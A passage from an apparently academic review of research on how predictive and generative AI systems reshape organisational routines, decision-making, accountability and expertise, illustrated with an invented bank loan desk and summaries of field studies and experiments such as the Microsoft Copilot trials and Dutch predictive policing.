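Generative AI adds another complication, because it often supplies the options a person chooses from. The Stockholm School of Economics' *How generative AI is reshaping creativity and decision-making* summarises an article by Sebastian Krakowski, who argues that predictive systems optimise known solutions while generative AI helps people explore new ones. Used properly, it can bring unfamiliar perspectives into a decision, and because it works in ordinary language, people outside technology companies can use it too. He wants organisations to use it to augment human work and to stop thinking of it mainly as a way to cut costs.

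A scoring model gives the officer a number for the farmer's application as it stands. A generative system could draft three repayment schedules built around the harvest, including one she might never have considered. She still chooses the action, but the system has supplied some of the options. Whether this widens her thinking depends on how she uses the drafts. If she used to devise schedules herself and now picks the first draft, she may consider fewer possibilities than before. Krakowski's argument therefore depends heavily on his qualification about proper use, and a study would have to compare the options officers considered with and without the system.

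*Beyond the tool view of AI* (2026), an editorial in the management journal *Strategic Organization*, argues that AI differs from earlier technology in another way. It says AI systems base claims about what is likely, optimal or true on patterns in data, whereas professionals rely on training, experience and judgement of the situation. These two ways of knowing then compete within an organisation. The editorial proposes that researchers study organisations as places where people struggle over what counts as credible evidence and who may interpret it.

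An officer might want to approve a baker's application because she has seen his order book and spoken to his landlord, even though his score puts him in the worst tenth of applicants. Her manager has no common scale for weighing these two kinds of reason. If the manager always asks officers to justify departing from the score but never asks them to justify following it, the manager has tacitly decided in favour of the score.

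The contest between scores and expert judgement probably began before AI. A clerk with a scorecard could overrule an experienced lender in much the same way, and insurers have relied on actuarial tables for far longer. AI may differ in how many judgements it now affects, and in how hard it is for a loan officer to dispute a score when she can't see what produced it.

### The people behind the system

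An officer who tells an applicant that "the system refused you" leaves out the people whose choices shaped the decision. Somebody at the supplier chose the loans used to train the model, perhaps mostly loans to people with salaries. Someone else decided that a payment 90 days late would count as a default. The bank's risk committee set the cut-off for refusals, and the branch's managers decided how many files an officer must finish in a day. Suppose that, with the same model and the same 1,000 applicants, officers refuse 180 when the committee allows a predicted risk of up to 10 per cent, and 240 when the committee lowers the limit to 8 per cent. The 60 additional refusals result from the committee's decision, which an account of what "the AI" did would omit.

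Anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human characteristics to things that are not human, is widespread in research as well as in advertising. *Rethinking How We Theorize AI in Organization and Management*, a critical review of the leading journals, finds that theories in the field rest on two core assumptions about AI, rationality and anthropomorphism, and that scholars have begun to debate both.

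In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) draw on anthropology and sociology to argue that people settle who or what counts as an agent through their dealings with each other, and that agency is not a property anyone could locate or measure inside an individual. What counts as an agent can therefore vary with the observer and the legal or technical setting. Companies may then have a motive to persuade the public that their models are agents, because blame can pass from the company or the developer to an opaque neural network. At a discussion reported in Ivey Business Journal's *Learning Agency in an AI World*, a speaker named Faik similarly warned that people who attribute agency to machines may in effect be handing power to those who control the machines and the data.

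The objection is strongest on blame and does less to explain what happened. Even a complete list of the people who made choices about the scoring model would not tell the manager how it treats farmers, because none of them chose that. She can say that the model's treatment of farmers surprised its makers and still hold the committee accountable for using it, just as a builder is accountable for a wall whose collapse he did not foresee. Plainer wording does not guarantee honesty either, since "the tool returned a refusal" hides the committee's role as much as "the AI refused" does.

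In *Rethinking Artificial Intelligence*, published in the Journal of Management Studies, Marta Stelmaszak, Mayur Joshi and Ioanna Constantiou define AI as an organising capability that arises only when people and algorithms work together, rather than an entity inside algorithms that thinks or acts by itself. In their example, Uber's matching algorithm decides nothing until riders request trips and drivers accept them. People and algorithms also depend on each other, because algorithms cannot set goals or interpret a context without human input, and people cannot match the speed and scale of algorithms. The capability changes as both adapt. Radiologists, for example, learn to question a diagnostic system's outputs more skilfully, and the system improves through the images they label.

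In their view, a manager who thinks of AI as a product will underestimate the supporting work it needs. They point to the drug company Novo Nordisk, which introduced Microsoft's Copilot assistant on a large scale. The company needed networks of enthusiastic staff, separate training for different functions, and support for employees when early excitement gave way to frustration. They also cite a report that 95 per cent of companies' generative AI pilots bring no measurable return. That figure is weak support for their explanation, because the pilots could also have failed due to poor software or badly chosen tasks.

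Much of this would also apply to Lotus Notes, which did little for Orlikowski's consultants until they worked with it and had a reason to. Connection and mutual dependence therefore do not distinguish AI from older technology. The third property comes closer because it includes algorithms that adapt through feedback, and the critics of the entity view agree with Berente and colleagues about learning. The critics' definition fits agentic systems less well. An agent that writes to applicants overnight depends on people for its goal and its data, but it sends the letters while nobody is at work, so it would be strange to say it does nothing until staff arrive.

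Kuss and Meske (2025), in *From Entity to Relation?*, see the same developments as reasons to doubt that agency ever belonged to separate entities. This brings the discussion back to entanglement, although more capable algorithms and less human oversight might also seem to be reasons for treating AI as an agent in its own right.

### What would turn out differently

Some of these disputes are only about wording. Two researchers could agree on who picked the training data, who set the cutoff, how the model treats every kind of applicant and how often the officer overrules it. They could also expect the same things to happen at the desk, yet one could call the system an agent and the other a tool. Their choice of word may still affect how a customer or a court assigns blame, so they have good reason to choose it carefully.

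Stelmaszak and colleagues argue that managers should design relations between people and algorithms instead of delegating to AI. Their disagreement with Baird and Maruping is also partly about wording, because a manager who follows Baird and Maruping has to decide how the officer and the system will coordinate, and that is already designing a relation. The approaches differ more in where a researcher starts. Under the delegation approach she looks first at the task and who holds it at each moment, while under the capability view she looks first at how the officer's skill and the model change together over months.

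Whether AI is seen as an entity or a capability affects what to expect when the bank opens a second branch with the same model. Someone who thinks the bank has bought an intelligent product would expect the new branch to lend about as well as the first from the start. On the capability view, the scores would be the same, but the new staff would make worse decisions until they learned when to question the scores. The bank could test this by sending a few experienced officers to one new branch and none to another, then comparing how the two branches' loans turned out.

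A manager can begin her investigation by reading a written rule, but if the model learned its rule and nobody can state it, she needs to run test cases, such as pairs of applications that are identical except that one income is seasonal. If the supplier retrains the model, comparing refusals before and after installation is not enough, because a jump in March could come from a February update that nobody at the branch knew about. She therefore needs the dates of the updates as well as the dates on the files.

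## How does a predictive system change the routine it enters?

At the loan desk described so far, the officer reads a score for every applicant and makes every decision herself. Suppose after a year the bank lets the system decide the clear cases and refer only the uncertain ones to her. She can approve or refuse a referred application, or send it to a second reader at head office, who decides. Anyone at the desk would probably still list the same four steps, but most applications no longer reach the officer.

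### From two paths to six

A path is the series of steps that one application follows. Before the bank bought the system, an application could follow two paths once the clerk had checked the documents, because the officer either approved or refused it. Now it can follow six. These invented figures show how 1,000 applications might divide among the six paths.

| Path | Before the system | With referrals |
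|---|---|---|
| System approves | – | 700 |
| System refuses | – | 180 |
| Officer approves (now only after a referral) | 800 | 45 |
| Officer refuses (now only after a referral) | 200 | 45 |
| Officer passes the file on, second reader approves | – | 15 |
| Officer passes the file on, second reader refuses | – | 15 |

The number of paths has risen from two to six, but 880 of the 1,000 applications now follow a path on which nobody at the bank looks at the case. The chance that two applications picked at random followed the same path was 68 per cent before the system and is 53 per cent now. The variety of the desk's work has therefore grown, but by much less than the number of paths. The officer's own work has changed far more. She used to see all 1,000 applications and approve four out of five. Now she sees 120, approves 45, refuses 45 and passes on 30, so she rarely has an easy file.

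Refusals have also risen from 200 to 240, and the system makes 180 of them without the officer. The manager can see this in the table, but she can't see how many of the 180 the officer would have approved. To estimate that, she could have the officer decide 50 of those files, mixed with some that the system approved, without seeing the system's decisions.

Brian Pentland, who with Feldman distinguished the ostensive and performative aspects of routines, has worked with colleagues on measuring their complexity from digital traces, the records software keeps of who did what and when. A researcher takes the log of a case-management program and draws a network, with a point for each kind of action and an arrow from each one to every action that followed it in at least one case file. The more paths through the network, the more complex the routine.

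In *The Dynamics of Drift in Digitized Processes* (2020), Pentland, Liu and colleagues simulated such a network, adding and removing a few arrows at a time. Small changes sometimes caused sudden bursts of complexity. The loan desk example helps explain why. If the second reader may return a file to the clerk once for more documents, and the system then scores it again, the six paths become twelve. If the officer may also return files, but each file can still be returned only once, there are eighteen.

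The number of paths depends on how finely the researcher divides the work. A log also records only what people do in the software, so it omits the clerk's phone call to an employer. An officer who studied a file for twenty minutes looks the same in the log as one who left it open over lunch.

A Finnish accounting company has a real arrangement much like the loan desk's. *Transition to Human-AI Work* (Ruissalo, 2024) follows it through 66 interviews between January 2020 and December 2021. Accountants there used to type in most of the bookkeeping entries for their clients' purchase invoices. The new system predicts the account and the tax value, and lists low-confidence predictions for an accountant to correct or confirm. Accountants can switch the system on for one client and off for a particular supplier, so unlike the loan officer, they have some control over which invoices reach them. However,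 the company's AI unit chose which tasks to automate and asked accountants only how they did them.

Ruissalo found that the accountants could adapt and expand their routines around the system, and that this might gradually change their roles. The evidence is mostly what accountants said about their own work, so it is a better guide to how the change felt than to how many invoices took each path.

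People can also reduce the number of paths on purpose. Timmer and Safavi (2024), in *Organizing complexity*, draw on six years of participant observation of an algorithmic routine that kept expanding. The people carrying it out deliberately limited how much they varied it, and eventually split it into three interdependent routines. A bank might similarly give farm loans their own desk once the exceptions for seasonal income have multiplied.

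### From deciding to explaining

Loan consultants at a large German bank no longer make lending decisions at all. Since 2017 they have entered the customer's details into an AI tool and clicked a button, and the tool has approved or refused the loan and set its conditions. *‘Let Me Explain’* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) reports about 31 days of observation at the bank between January 2019 and January 2025, and interviews and informal conversations with 55 consultants and 15 customers. The study is recent, but the tool dates from the same period as those in much older articles.

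Consultants had previously worked within fixed criteria but had a good deal of discretion. They could, for example, grant a borderline loan at a higher interest rate. After the change, they still had to tell customers the result. The tool produced a page of reasons for each refusal, but the reasons often puzzled the consultants. One could not see how "unstable financial situation" applied to someone with an above-average income and no debts.

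Many consultants responded by keeping the screen turned away and giving customers their own reasons for the tool's decisions, which Mayer and colleagues call masking. They might say that inflation had led to a new income threshold. One told a customer that his credit history must contain a negative entry, although the customer knew of no debts. The consultants feared that customers who saw the tool make the decision would wonder why they needed a consultant.

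After the bank removed one step from the consultants' work, the consultants added a new one, making up a reason to give customers. Nobody designed this step, and no log would record it. It persisted because customers apply only once or a few times over several years and tend to assume that the consultant knows best. Those who weren't convinced could try another bank, so the consultants seldom learned that their explanations had failed.

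Mayer and colleagues compared the bank with a plant-breeding company, where they observed seed sorters for about 170 days between March 2021 and April 2023. The sorters had judged seed by eye and hand until the company introduced machines that sorted it using X-ray and other images. At first the sorters masked too, telling the supply chain managers that a batch was poor because of its colour, whatever the model had detected. But the managers needed to know which country could use the batch, and they kept asking questions. The sorters began studying the images and learned to connect some patterns with late or uneven growth. Eventually they met the managers weekly and taught them to read the images. The sorters ended up with more authority than before the machines arrived.

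The third organisation in the comparison was a consumer goods company, where recruiters welcomed their system from the start. Senior managers had often dismissed the recruiters' judgement of candidates, so the recruiters presented the system's scores and graphs as facts, even though some of them did not know why it had picked out particular personality traits.

Mayer and colleagues attribute these differences to whether clients regarded the experts' knowledge as unique and whether experts met the same clients often enough to learn what those clients needed. That is plausible, but the organisations also differed in other ways. For example, someone eventually finds out how a batch of seed grows, but the bank never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Even if consultants had met the same customers every week, they might still have had no way to check what the reasons given by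 the tool meant.

### The people in between

Sometimes a new role appears between a model and its users. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) studies such a role at the Dutch police, and *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (Waardenburg, 2021) gives a longer account. Waardenburg observed the intelligence department of one city police station for 565 hours between October 2016 and April 2019, and conducted 33 interviews with the groups involved.

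The police's own data scientists finished the first version of the Crime Anticipation System in 2013. It divided the country into small squares and used three years of records to predict where and when crimes such as burglary and car theft would occur in the coming week. The predictions came from logistic regression, a standard statistical method, with 47 variables, including average house prices and recent burglaries. The squares where crime was most likely appeared in colour on a map.

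Police managers didn't look at the map of predictions. Intelligence officers took on the job of turning it into advice. Until then, they had been low-status office staff who searched databases on request. At first the officers copied out every prediction, which meant choosing from a drop-down menu 168 times a week. The managers found the lists too long and wanted to know the causes of the predictions, which the map did not show.

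The intelligence officers then tried to find out how the system worked. The data scientists showed them the variables, but not which ones mattered for a given square. The officers read old burglary reports and worked out why the system forecast so many burglaries for the morning. A family that is out from eight until six can only report that the burglary happened between those times, and the system appeared to use eight as the time of the burglary. The officers suggested a different calculation, but the data scientists defended their own as the only scientifically proven one.

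They had more success with the police. After meeting with patrol officers and managers, they cut their list from an average of 28 time slots and 56 locations to five time slots and two locations. They also added details such as outdated locks, and sometimes the names of possible suspects. The police had kept data about individuals out of the system to prevent profiling. An auditor who examined only the model would have found this safeguard intact, although the advice that managers received could name suspects.

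In the end the intelligence officers stopped relying on the predictions. They had a simpler Excel tool that organised past police reports without a learning algorithm, and they used the official system mainly to check whether its predictions matched their own conclusions. They gave managers a single slide of advice and did not mention its source. The managers usually followed the advice without knowing that the system no longer produced it. The intelligence officers had also gained a regular place in management meetings.

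Waardenburg and colleagues attribute this outcome largely to the opacity of learning algorithms, but the organisation itself seems to have made a fairly readable model opaque to the people who had to explain it. Logistic regression gives each variable a weight, so the data scientists could probably have listed the main contributors to each prediction. One intelligence officer said that even the top three would have helped. But the data scientists worked in a different building, met the intelligence officers about twice a year and believed that such explanations were beyond human reasoning.

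The system also affected people who never used its predictions. In another part of the thesis, Waardenburg studies patrol officers, whose reports supply the police with data. The officers sometimes avoided work on the street or departed from protocol because they anticipated what they would have to record about an incident. Similarly, a bank clerk who knows that a farmer's income takes half an hour to enter might start discouraging farmers from applying.

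### What one organisation cannot show

During Waardenburg's fieldwork, burglaries in the station's area fell by 47 per cent in a year and the station won a national award. Managers gave much of the credit to the algorithm. Waardenburg notes that criminals may have moved from burglary to cybercrime. Nobody could tell whether the system had caused the fall without comparing the station with similar ones that lacked it. The intelligence officers had also edited the predictions heavily, so even if the system's use had been shown to reduce burglaries, the reduction might have been due to their work.

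Most field studies of AI and routines follow one organisation and have no comparison group. They can show in detail how one change led to another, which a survey rarely can, but not how common the process is or how much would have changed anyway. Interviews with experts cover more organisations but give less direct evidence. *AI-augmented government transformation* (Tangi, Rodriguez Müller and Janssen, 2025), for instance, concludes from such interviews, without observing the routines as they changed, that AI alters operational routines in public administrations.

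Researchers can combine close observation with a comparison. In *Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer’s craft*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher describe riding along with officers during an experiment in a large American police department. The experiment randomly assigned marked cars to some predicted areas and unmarked cars to others. This allows a fair comparison of results, while the ride-alongs show where the predictions fitted the officers' craft and where they conflicted with it. A bank could do the same by drawing lots to choose which ten of its twenty branches start referrals, and placing an observer in two branches with referrals and two without.

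### Pretending to comply

Workers who dislike a system may pretend to use it and carry on as before. In *Algorithms in Practice* (2017), the sociologist Angèle Christin compared web newsrooms, where software showed journalists how many people read each article, with American criminal courts, where software scored defendants' risk of reoffending. In both, she found a gap between what the tools were meant to do and what people did with them. Staff were slow to use them, manipulated the numbers or criticised the tools openly. A manager who counted the courts that had installed the risk-scoring software would have learned little about how judges made decisions.

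Such pretence can also bring about the change that people hoped to avoid. Pachidi, Berends and colleagues (2021), in *Make Way for the Algorithms*, studied the sales department of a telecommunications company. Its account managers relied on personal contact and long relationships to understand their customers. Data scientists introduced models that instead predicted sales opportunities from large datasets. The account managers pretended to go along, and the data scientists presented the technology in its best light. These displays reinforced each other, and the company eventually adopted the models fully.

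Pachidi and colleagues describe the result as a new regime of knowing, meaning a shared understanding of what is worth knowing, how people should find it out and who has the authority to decide such matters. At the telecoms company, knowing a customer came to mean having a prediction about them rather than a relationship with them. This changed more than the order of steps, because an account manager who drew on conversations with a customer to dispute a prediction no longer had the kind of evidence that counted.

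Something similar could explain how the loan desk came to have its six paths. If the officer had ignored the scores for a year but ticked "score considered" on every file to avoid arguments, head office would have seen a report that officers considered the score in 99 per cent of decisions and, since most applications are easy, agreed with it in 90 per cent. It might well have concluded that the officer added little in the clear cases. If she had objected openly, somebody might have looked at the 10 per cent where officers disagreed with the score before drawing that conclusion.

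The judges and journalists Christin studied limited the tools' role in their work, while the account managers lost their old way of working. This may be because judges have legal authority over their decisions, whereas a company can reorganise its sales staff when it likes. Testing that explanation would need more than these few cases, which come from very different kinds of work.

Experts who work closely with developers can change the system as well as their own work. In *When the Machine Meets the Expert* (2021), van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman report a two-year ethnography of developers building a hiring system for a large international organisation. The developers first wanted to find the signs of a good employee in data alone, without involving recruitment experts. But the system also had to be relevant to the organisation, so they alternated between excluding the experts' knowledge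 and including it. Working with the system made people reflect on how they had been judging candidates. The resulting hiring practice combined machine learning with expert judgement.

The Dutch intelligence officers had relevant knowledge too, such as their discovery about burglary times, but the data scientists did not use it. The different outcomes suggest that a bank should ask whether its supplier will change the model when one of its officers reports a problem with seasonal incomes. If not, the officer's knowledge can affect only the work done around the model.

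### One part of an assemblage

Because a predictive system's effects depend so much on the people and tools around it, some researchers now study them all together. Glaser, Valadão and Hannigan, in *Algorithms and Routine Dynamics* (2021), treat an algorithm as part of an assemblage of theories, artefacts, people and practices. The research they review shows that algorithms make decisions, carry their designers' intentions and have performative effects, meaning that a model helps to bring about the world it describes.

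At the loan desk, the assemblage includes the theory that a payment 90 days late is a default, artefacts such as the entry screen and the cut-off, the clerk's monthly averages, and the officer's habit of passing difficult files upwards. If the system refuses young farmers because they have short credit histories, it might have a performative effect that inspecting the code alone would not reveal. Without loans, the farmers can't build longer histories, so next year's data will again show young farmers with short ones.

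The organisation chart can be part of the assemblage too. *“Rolling Up the Leaf Node” To New Levels of Analysis* (Valentine and Hinds, 2021) reports a ten-month study of a retail technology company. The company had originally coordinated one professional group's decisions through a hierarchy that worked like a decision tree, with each person responsible for a branch. Nobody had examined how this division affected the decisions. Algorithmic decision-making gave the company a different, conflicting way to structure the work.

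A bank might have one loan officer for farms and another for shops, each with a separate lending budget. If a model ranked every applicant on one scale, the bank might find that the farm officer was refusing safer applicants than some the shop officer approved, and the separate budgets would look arbitrary. The bank could then merge them, which would change both officers' jobs more than the scores did.

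Data scientists also work with assemblages when they build models. In *Algorithmic Organizing* (2025), a volume edited by Glaser, Moser and colleagues, Valadão, Glaser and Hannigan describe data scientists combining provisional artefacts to produce new insights. A bank that buys a finished model may therefore be buying temporary choices that nobody revisited.

The assemblage view is a reason to look beyond the software, but it is too broad to show where to look first. Almost anything at a bank is connected to the scoring system in some way. To learn which connections matter, someone still has to change one part and see what happens to the rest, or compare two branches that differ in that part and little else.

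### Revising the model and missing the change

A routine can also fail to change when it should. *Algorithmic Routines and Dynamic Inertia* (Omidvar, Safavi and Glaser, 2023) reconstructs how the credit rating agency Moody's rated debt in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. Moody's analysts revised their model repeatedly, but the revisions never caught up with changes in the market.

Omidvar and colleagues call this "dynamic inertia" and identify several causes. Analysts adjusted the model's theory only within narrow limits, and people gradually stopped questioning assumptions about its inputs. Simulations made an unknown future look manageable. Specialists worked separately, so few people could see the whole. The ratings routine used conventional models rather than modern machine learning, but a bank could repeat each of these mistakes even with a system it retrains every year.

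For instance, the loan desk's model might have learned from a decade of good harvests. Each January the supplier retrains it and reports slightly better accuracy on the previous year's loans. If the river that irrigates the district is drying up, retraining on past repayments will not reveal this until farmers start to default, even though the yearly reports suggest that the model is adapting steadily. The officer who visits farms may have noticed already, but she now sees only the applications that the model scores as doubtful.

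Omidvar and colleagues already knew that the ratings had failed when they did the study. Other organisations may have revised their models just as narrowly and come to no harm because their markets stayed stable. The case shows how revising a model can hide inertia, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Learning from fewer cases

Removing routine work can also affect how people become experts. The clearest evidence comes from surgical robots. These are not AI, since a surgeon controls every movement from a console. Matthew Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2019) draws on a two-year ethnography at five sites and interviews about surgical training at 13 leading American teaching hospitals. In open surgery, trainees learned by taking on a growing share of the operation. With the robot, an experienced surgeon needed much less help, and trainees had far fewer chances to operate.

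Only a minority of trainees became competent at robotic surgery, and they did so largely outside the approved training. They specialised early, and their general education suffered. They also rehearsed away from the operating theatre and took on difficult work with little supervision. Trainees still attended operations as part of the hospitals' training programme, so its failure was easy to miss.

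Predictive systems could have a similar effect when they take the easy cases, although Beane's study cannot show that they do. A new loan officer used to learn on ordinary applications, where a more experienced colleague could quickly check her decisions. At the desk with referrals, a new officer's first file is one the model could not settle. Her natural response is to send it to the second reader, whose reasoning she may never hear.

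The bank could set aside 100 of the 880 clear applications each quarter and let trainees decide them before they see the system's answer. This would slow those applications and add new paths to the desk, including one for cases where the trainee and the system disagree. It would also give the manager a regular supply of ordinary files that a person had read.

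## What changes when the system writes, plans and carries out tasks?

For each application that the scoring system refers to her, the loan officer still writes a two-page credit memo on the applicant's circumstances and the reasons for her decision. The bank could now give her a generative system that drafts the memo from the documents in the file. Unlike the score, which gave her one more thing to consider, this system would do part of her work. She would move from writing the memo to telling the system what to cover, checking the draft, and making sure it agrees with the letter to the applicant, which another tool has drafted.

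Checking the draft is hard because writing the memo was also how she read the file. The memo used to take her 40 minutes, most of which she spent on payslips and bank statements. Comparing every line of the draft with the documents takes 25 minutes, and reading only the draft takes five. So 20 of the 35 minutes she could save come from not opening the documents. If she reads only the draft, she may still notice a wrong figure, but if it leaves out a farmer's contract with a mill, she has no way to tell.

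### More coding, less managing

Software developers were among the first to work this way in large numbers. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) studies maintainers, the people who run open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and change. Besides writing code, maintainers answer requests and review other people's contributions, and many complain that this leaves too little time for coding. In June 2022, GitHub, which hosts their projects, publicly released Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a developer types.

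GitHub gave free access to developers who ranked high enough on an internal list. Those just above and just below the cut-off should be much alike, so any later difference between them probably comes from the free access. Hoffmann and colleagues used this comparison, called a regression discontinuity design, starting from weekly records of 187,489 developers and following the effects over two years. With free access, developers devoted a larger share of their activity to coding and a smaller share to project management. They also did more work on their own and explored more unfamiliar projects. The main shifts were larger among less able developers.

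In theory, people who code faster may or may not spend less time managing. In the October 2024 version, Hoffmann and colleagues model a worker who divides a fixed amount of effort between coding and managing, and they assume the assistant reduces the effort coding takes. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily the worker replaces one activity with the other. For a worker who has ten hours and originally splits them equally, the hours of managing are 10 / (1 + p^(1−σ)), where p is the effort a piece of code takes with the assistant as a fraction of the effort it took before. The table shows what happens if the assistant halves that effort and each piece of either kind of work originally took an hour.

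| Case | Hours coding | Hours managing | Pieces of code | Managing as a share of all pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the assistant | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 50% |
| Easy to substitute (σ = 2) | 6.7 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 20% |
| In between (σ = 1) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 33% |
| Hard to substitute (σ = 0.5) | 4.1 | 5.9 | 8.3 | 41% |

Managing makes up a smaller share of the pieces in every case, even when the worker spends more hours on it, because there is so much more code. A smaller share of recorded activity is therefore weak evidence that maintainers spent less time managing. In GitHub's *Inside the research*, Hoffmann describes the result as a reduction in project management activities and adds that the effects were strongest in the first year. GitHub helped fund the study and employed one of its five authors. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, employed another.

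Hoffmann and colleagues expected that developers would work alone more because an assistant can answer questions they would otherwise have asked someone else. At the loan desk, a clerk who is unsure how to enter a farmer's income could ask the system instead of the officer. She would get her answer sooner, but the officer would no longer hear that seasonal incomes keep confusing people.

### Email changed and meetings did not

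Open-source developers can rearrange their work more freely than most employees. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in ordinary offices, which Microsoft ran with 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of the 7,137 workers received Microsoft 365 Copilot, which drafts and summarises inside email, documents and video meetings and is a different product from GitHub Copilot. Records from Microsoft's software showed how long people spent on each activity, but not the content of their work.

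Before the experiment, workers spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. Receiving a Copilot licence reduced this by 1.3 hours. Many people with a licence hardly used it, so Dillon and colleagues also estimated the effect on those who became regular users because of the licence, using Copilot in at least half of the weeks. The estimated reduction for this group was 3.6 hours, or 31 per cent. This figure is in effect 1.3 hours divided by the group's share of workers, which must be about 36 per cent. The calculation attributes the whole saving to this group, so 3.6 hours is too high if occasional users also saved time.

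Time in meetings hardly changed, although people used Copilot in the meeting software more than anywhere else. Dillon and colleagues favour the explanation that workers can change how they handle their inboxes on their own, but need everyone's agreement to shorten a meeting. People with Copilot were slightly more likely to arrive late or leave early, which they could decide for themselves. Dillon and colleagues also considered whether Copilot made meetings more productive and people held more of them, which cancelled out any time saved. The kinds of meeting should then have changed, but they found little sign of this.

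The results for documents fit this explanation less well. Regular users were about 25 per cent faster at finishing documents they edited with colleagues, but showed no clear gain on those they wrote alone. A lead editor can use Copilot to keep up with colleagues' changes without negotiating anything, so these results may still be compatible with the explanation. People completed about the same number of documents as before, which suggests they had not taken on new responsibilities.

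If coordination was the obstacle, people whose colleagues also had Copilot should have changed more. Dillon and colleagues found no significant difference, but the test was weak, because even in the half of the sample with more licensed colleagues, only 37 per cent of close colleagues had a licence on average. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of over 6,000 workers at 56 firms, found that meeting time fell significantly at as many firms as it rose, so an average near zero could hide real changes in both directions. A worker's firm was also the best predictor of how often they used Copilot, well ahead of their previous work habits.

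Microsoft sells Copilot, and the experiment tested an early version that few of the participants' colleagues had. It is better evidence of what happens when a firm hands out licences without changing its routines than of what a firm could achieve by redesigning them.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, developed product ideas in a one-day workshop. They were randomly assigned to work alone or in pairs, with or without generative AI. Each pair had one research and development specialist and one commercial specialist. People working alone with AI produced proposals of about the same quality as pairs without it. Without AI, research and development specialists tended to propose technical ideas and commercial specialists commercial ones, but with AI both groups proposed a more balanced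 mix.

For this task, the system supplied some of what a colleague from another department would have contributed. But colleagues also carry out proposals and object to unworkable ones, which a one-day exercise cannot measure. The experiment doesn't contradict the Microsoft result, because the researchers at Procter & Gamble decided who worked alone. At most of Microsoft's partner firms, no one had cancelled meetings because one participant had an AI assistant.

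Surveys from Denmark suggest that employers do eventually rearrange work. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) finds that employers reorganise tasks and that the new ones include producing content, overseeing AI and integrating it with other work. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), describes two surveys from late 2023 and 2024, covering 25,000 workers in 11 occupations and 7,000 workplaces and linked to employment records. The surveys cover far more kinds of work than the software studies, but they rely on people's own descriptions of their tasks.

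### Assistant, arbiter and manager

An agentic system can plan and carry out tasks as well as draft text. The agent that chases missing payslips at the loan desk might also write the memo and add a phone call to the clerk's to-do list. How this affects someone depends on whether the system helps them, makes a decision they must explain, or assigns them work.

In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) call these roles assistant, arbiter and manager. They interviewed 16 American workers at their workplaces for about 90 minutes each. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in jobs where a system scheduled work or recommended decisions. The systems were mostly diagnostic aids, underwriting programs and schedulers, not agents that plan their own steps. The researchers call them agentic because their outputs suggest, decide or direct what happens at work.

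The doctors used the systems as assistants and made the final decisions themselves. They wanted help checking an output against their own judgement. One radiologist wanted a warning when poor scan quality might make the system less reliable. He also wanted different displays for experts and trainees, since an experienced doctor may need only a brief signal while a trainee needs to follow the reasoning.

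In finance, an automated underwriting system approved or refused loans, and bank staff had to explain its decisions. One loan officer recalled two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan. All he could tell the other was that he was sorry. Another banker wanted to know how to get a customer approved: "Which levers do I need to pull?" Staff remained accountable for decisions they could not make, which Lee and colleagues call accountability-authority asymmetry. The German consultants whom Mayer and colleagues observed were in a similar position, and many made up reasons for the decisions.

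Where the system acted as a manager, people had to justify departing from its recommendations but not following them. A recruiting director said that anyone who disagreed with a recommendation had to explain themselves to the team. At a chain where software assigned the workstations, a crew member wondered why the same colleague was always at the bar. Explaining one shift's assignments would not have answered his question, which was about a pattern over many weeks. He also missed talking to managers and other workers, because he now had much less to discuss with them.

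The study cannot separate the effect of the role from that of the occupation, because all the assistants were in healthcare and all the arbiters in finance. Bankers might want reasons they can pass on to customers even if they made the decisions themselves. The three roles are still useful for describing agents, since one agent can fill all of them in an evening. For example, it drafts a memo for the officer, closes an application because the applicant has not replied for 14 days, and fills the clerk's list for the morning. The officer can correct the memo, but the clerk has a morning's work that she did not plan, and the first call may come from the applicant, asking why the bank closed the application.

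### From one agent to the next

Larger systems divide a job among several agents. One plans, others gather information or write, and another reviews. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Liu, 2026) describes this division of work as the main difference from earlier workplace software. The planning agent's output can set the structure of the task, and the reviewing agent's criticism can set the standard for accepting the result. Agents may have planned, revised and verified a piece of work before any person sees it.

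Suppose a planning agent reads a farmer's application and writes "confirm regular income from the last three months". A second agent collects three months of bank statements, which show no income because the farmer was paid for the harvest in the autumn. A third writes a memo saying that the applicant has no income, and a fourth compares the memo with the statements and finds no discrepancy. Every agent after the first has done its task correctly. The officer could find the mistake by reading the plan, but she has little reason to look for it because the memo makes a consistent, well-documented case for refusal.

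Liu calls the cost of making one agent's information usable by the next "contextual transaction cost". It includes the time and computing spent on the hand-off, details left out of summaries, gradual changes of meaning, and the work of verification. Adding agents is worthwhile only if the gains from specialisation, parallel work, diverse approaches and checking exceed this cost plus ordinary computing costs and the risks of losing control. In the farmer's case, the later agents might have avoided the mistake if they had worked from the complete file instead of the planner's instruction.

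The evidence comes from a simulation of 8,000 tasks under seven ways of organising agents, and from logged runs of real language models on software repair, legal review and other tasks. Arrangements that imitated human teams often did worse when they added hand-offs that lost information, while arrangements with a shared record did better. A simulation's results largely follow from its assumptions, and Liu did not study agents inside a working organisation. The results are a reason to examine hand-offs, but a bank could not use them to estimate how often its own would fail.

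Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, similarly note that users can see only partly or indirectly what individual agents do. This is a position paper with no new data. Logs can show users more, but the reasons a model gives in a log may not match how it produced the output.

### Eleven days and a million lines

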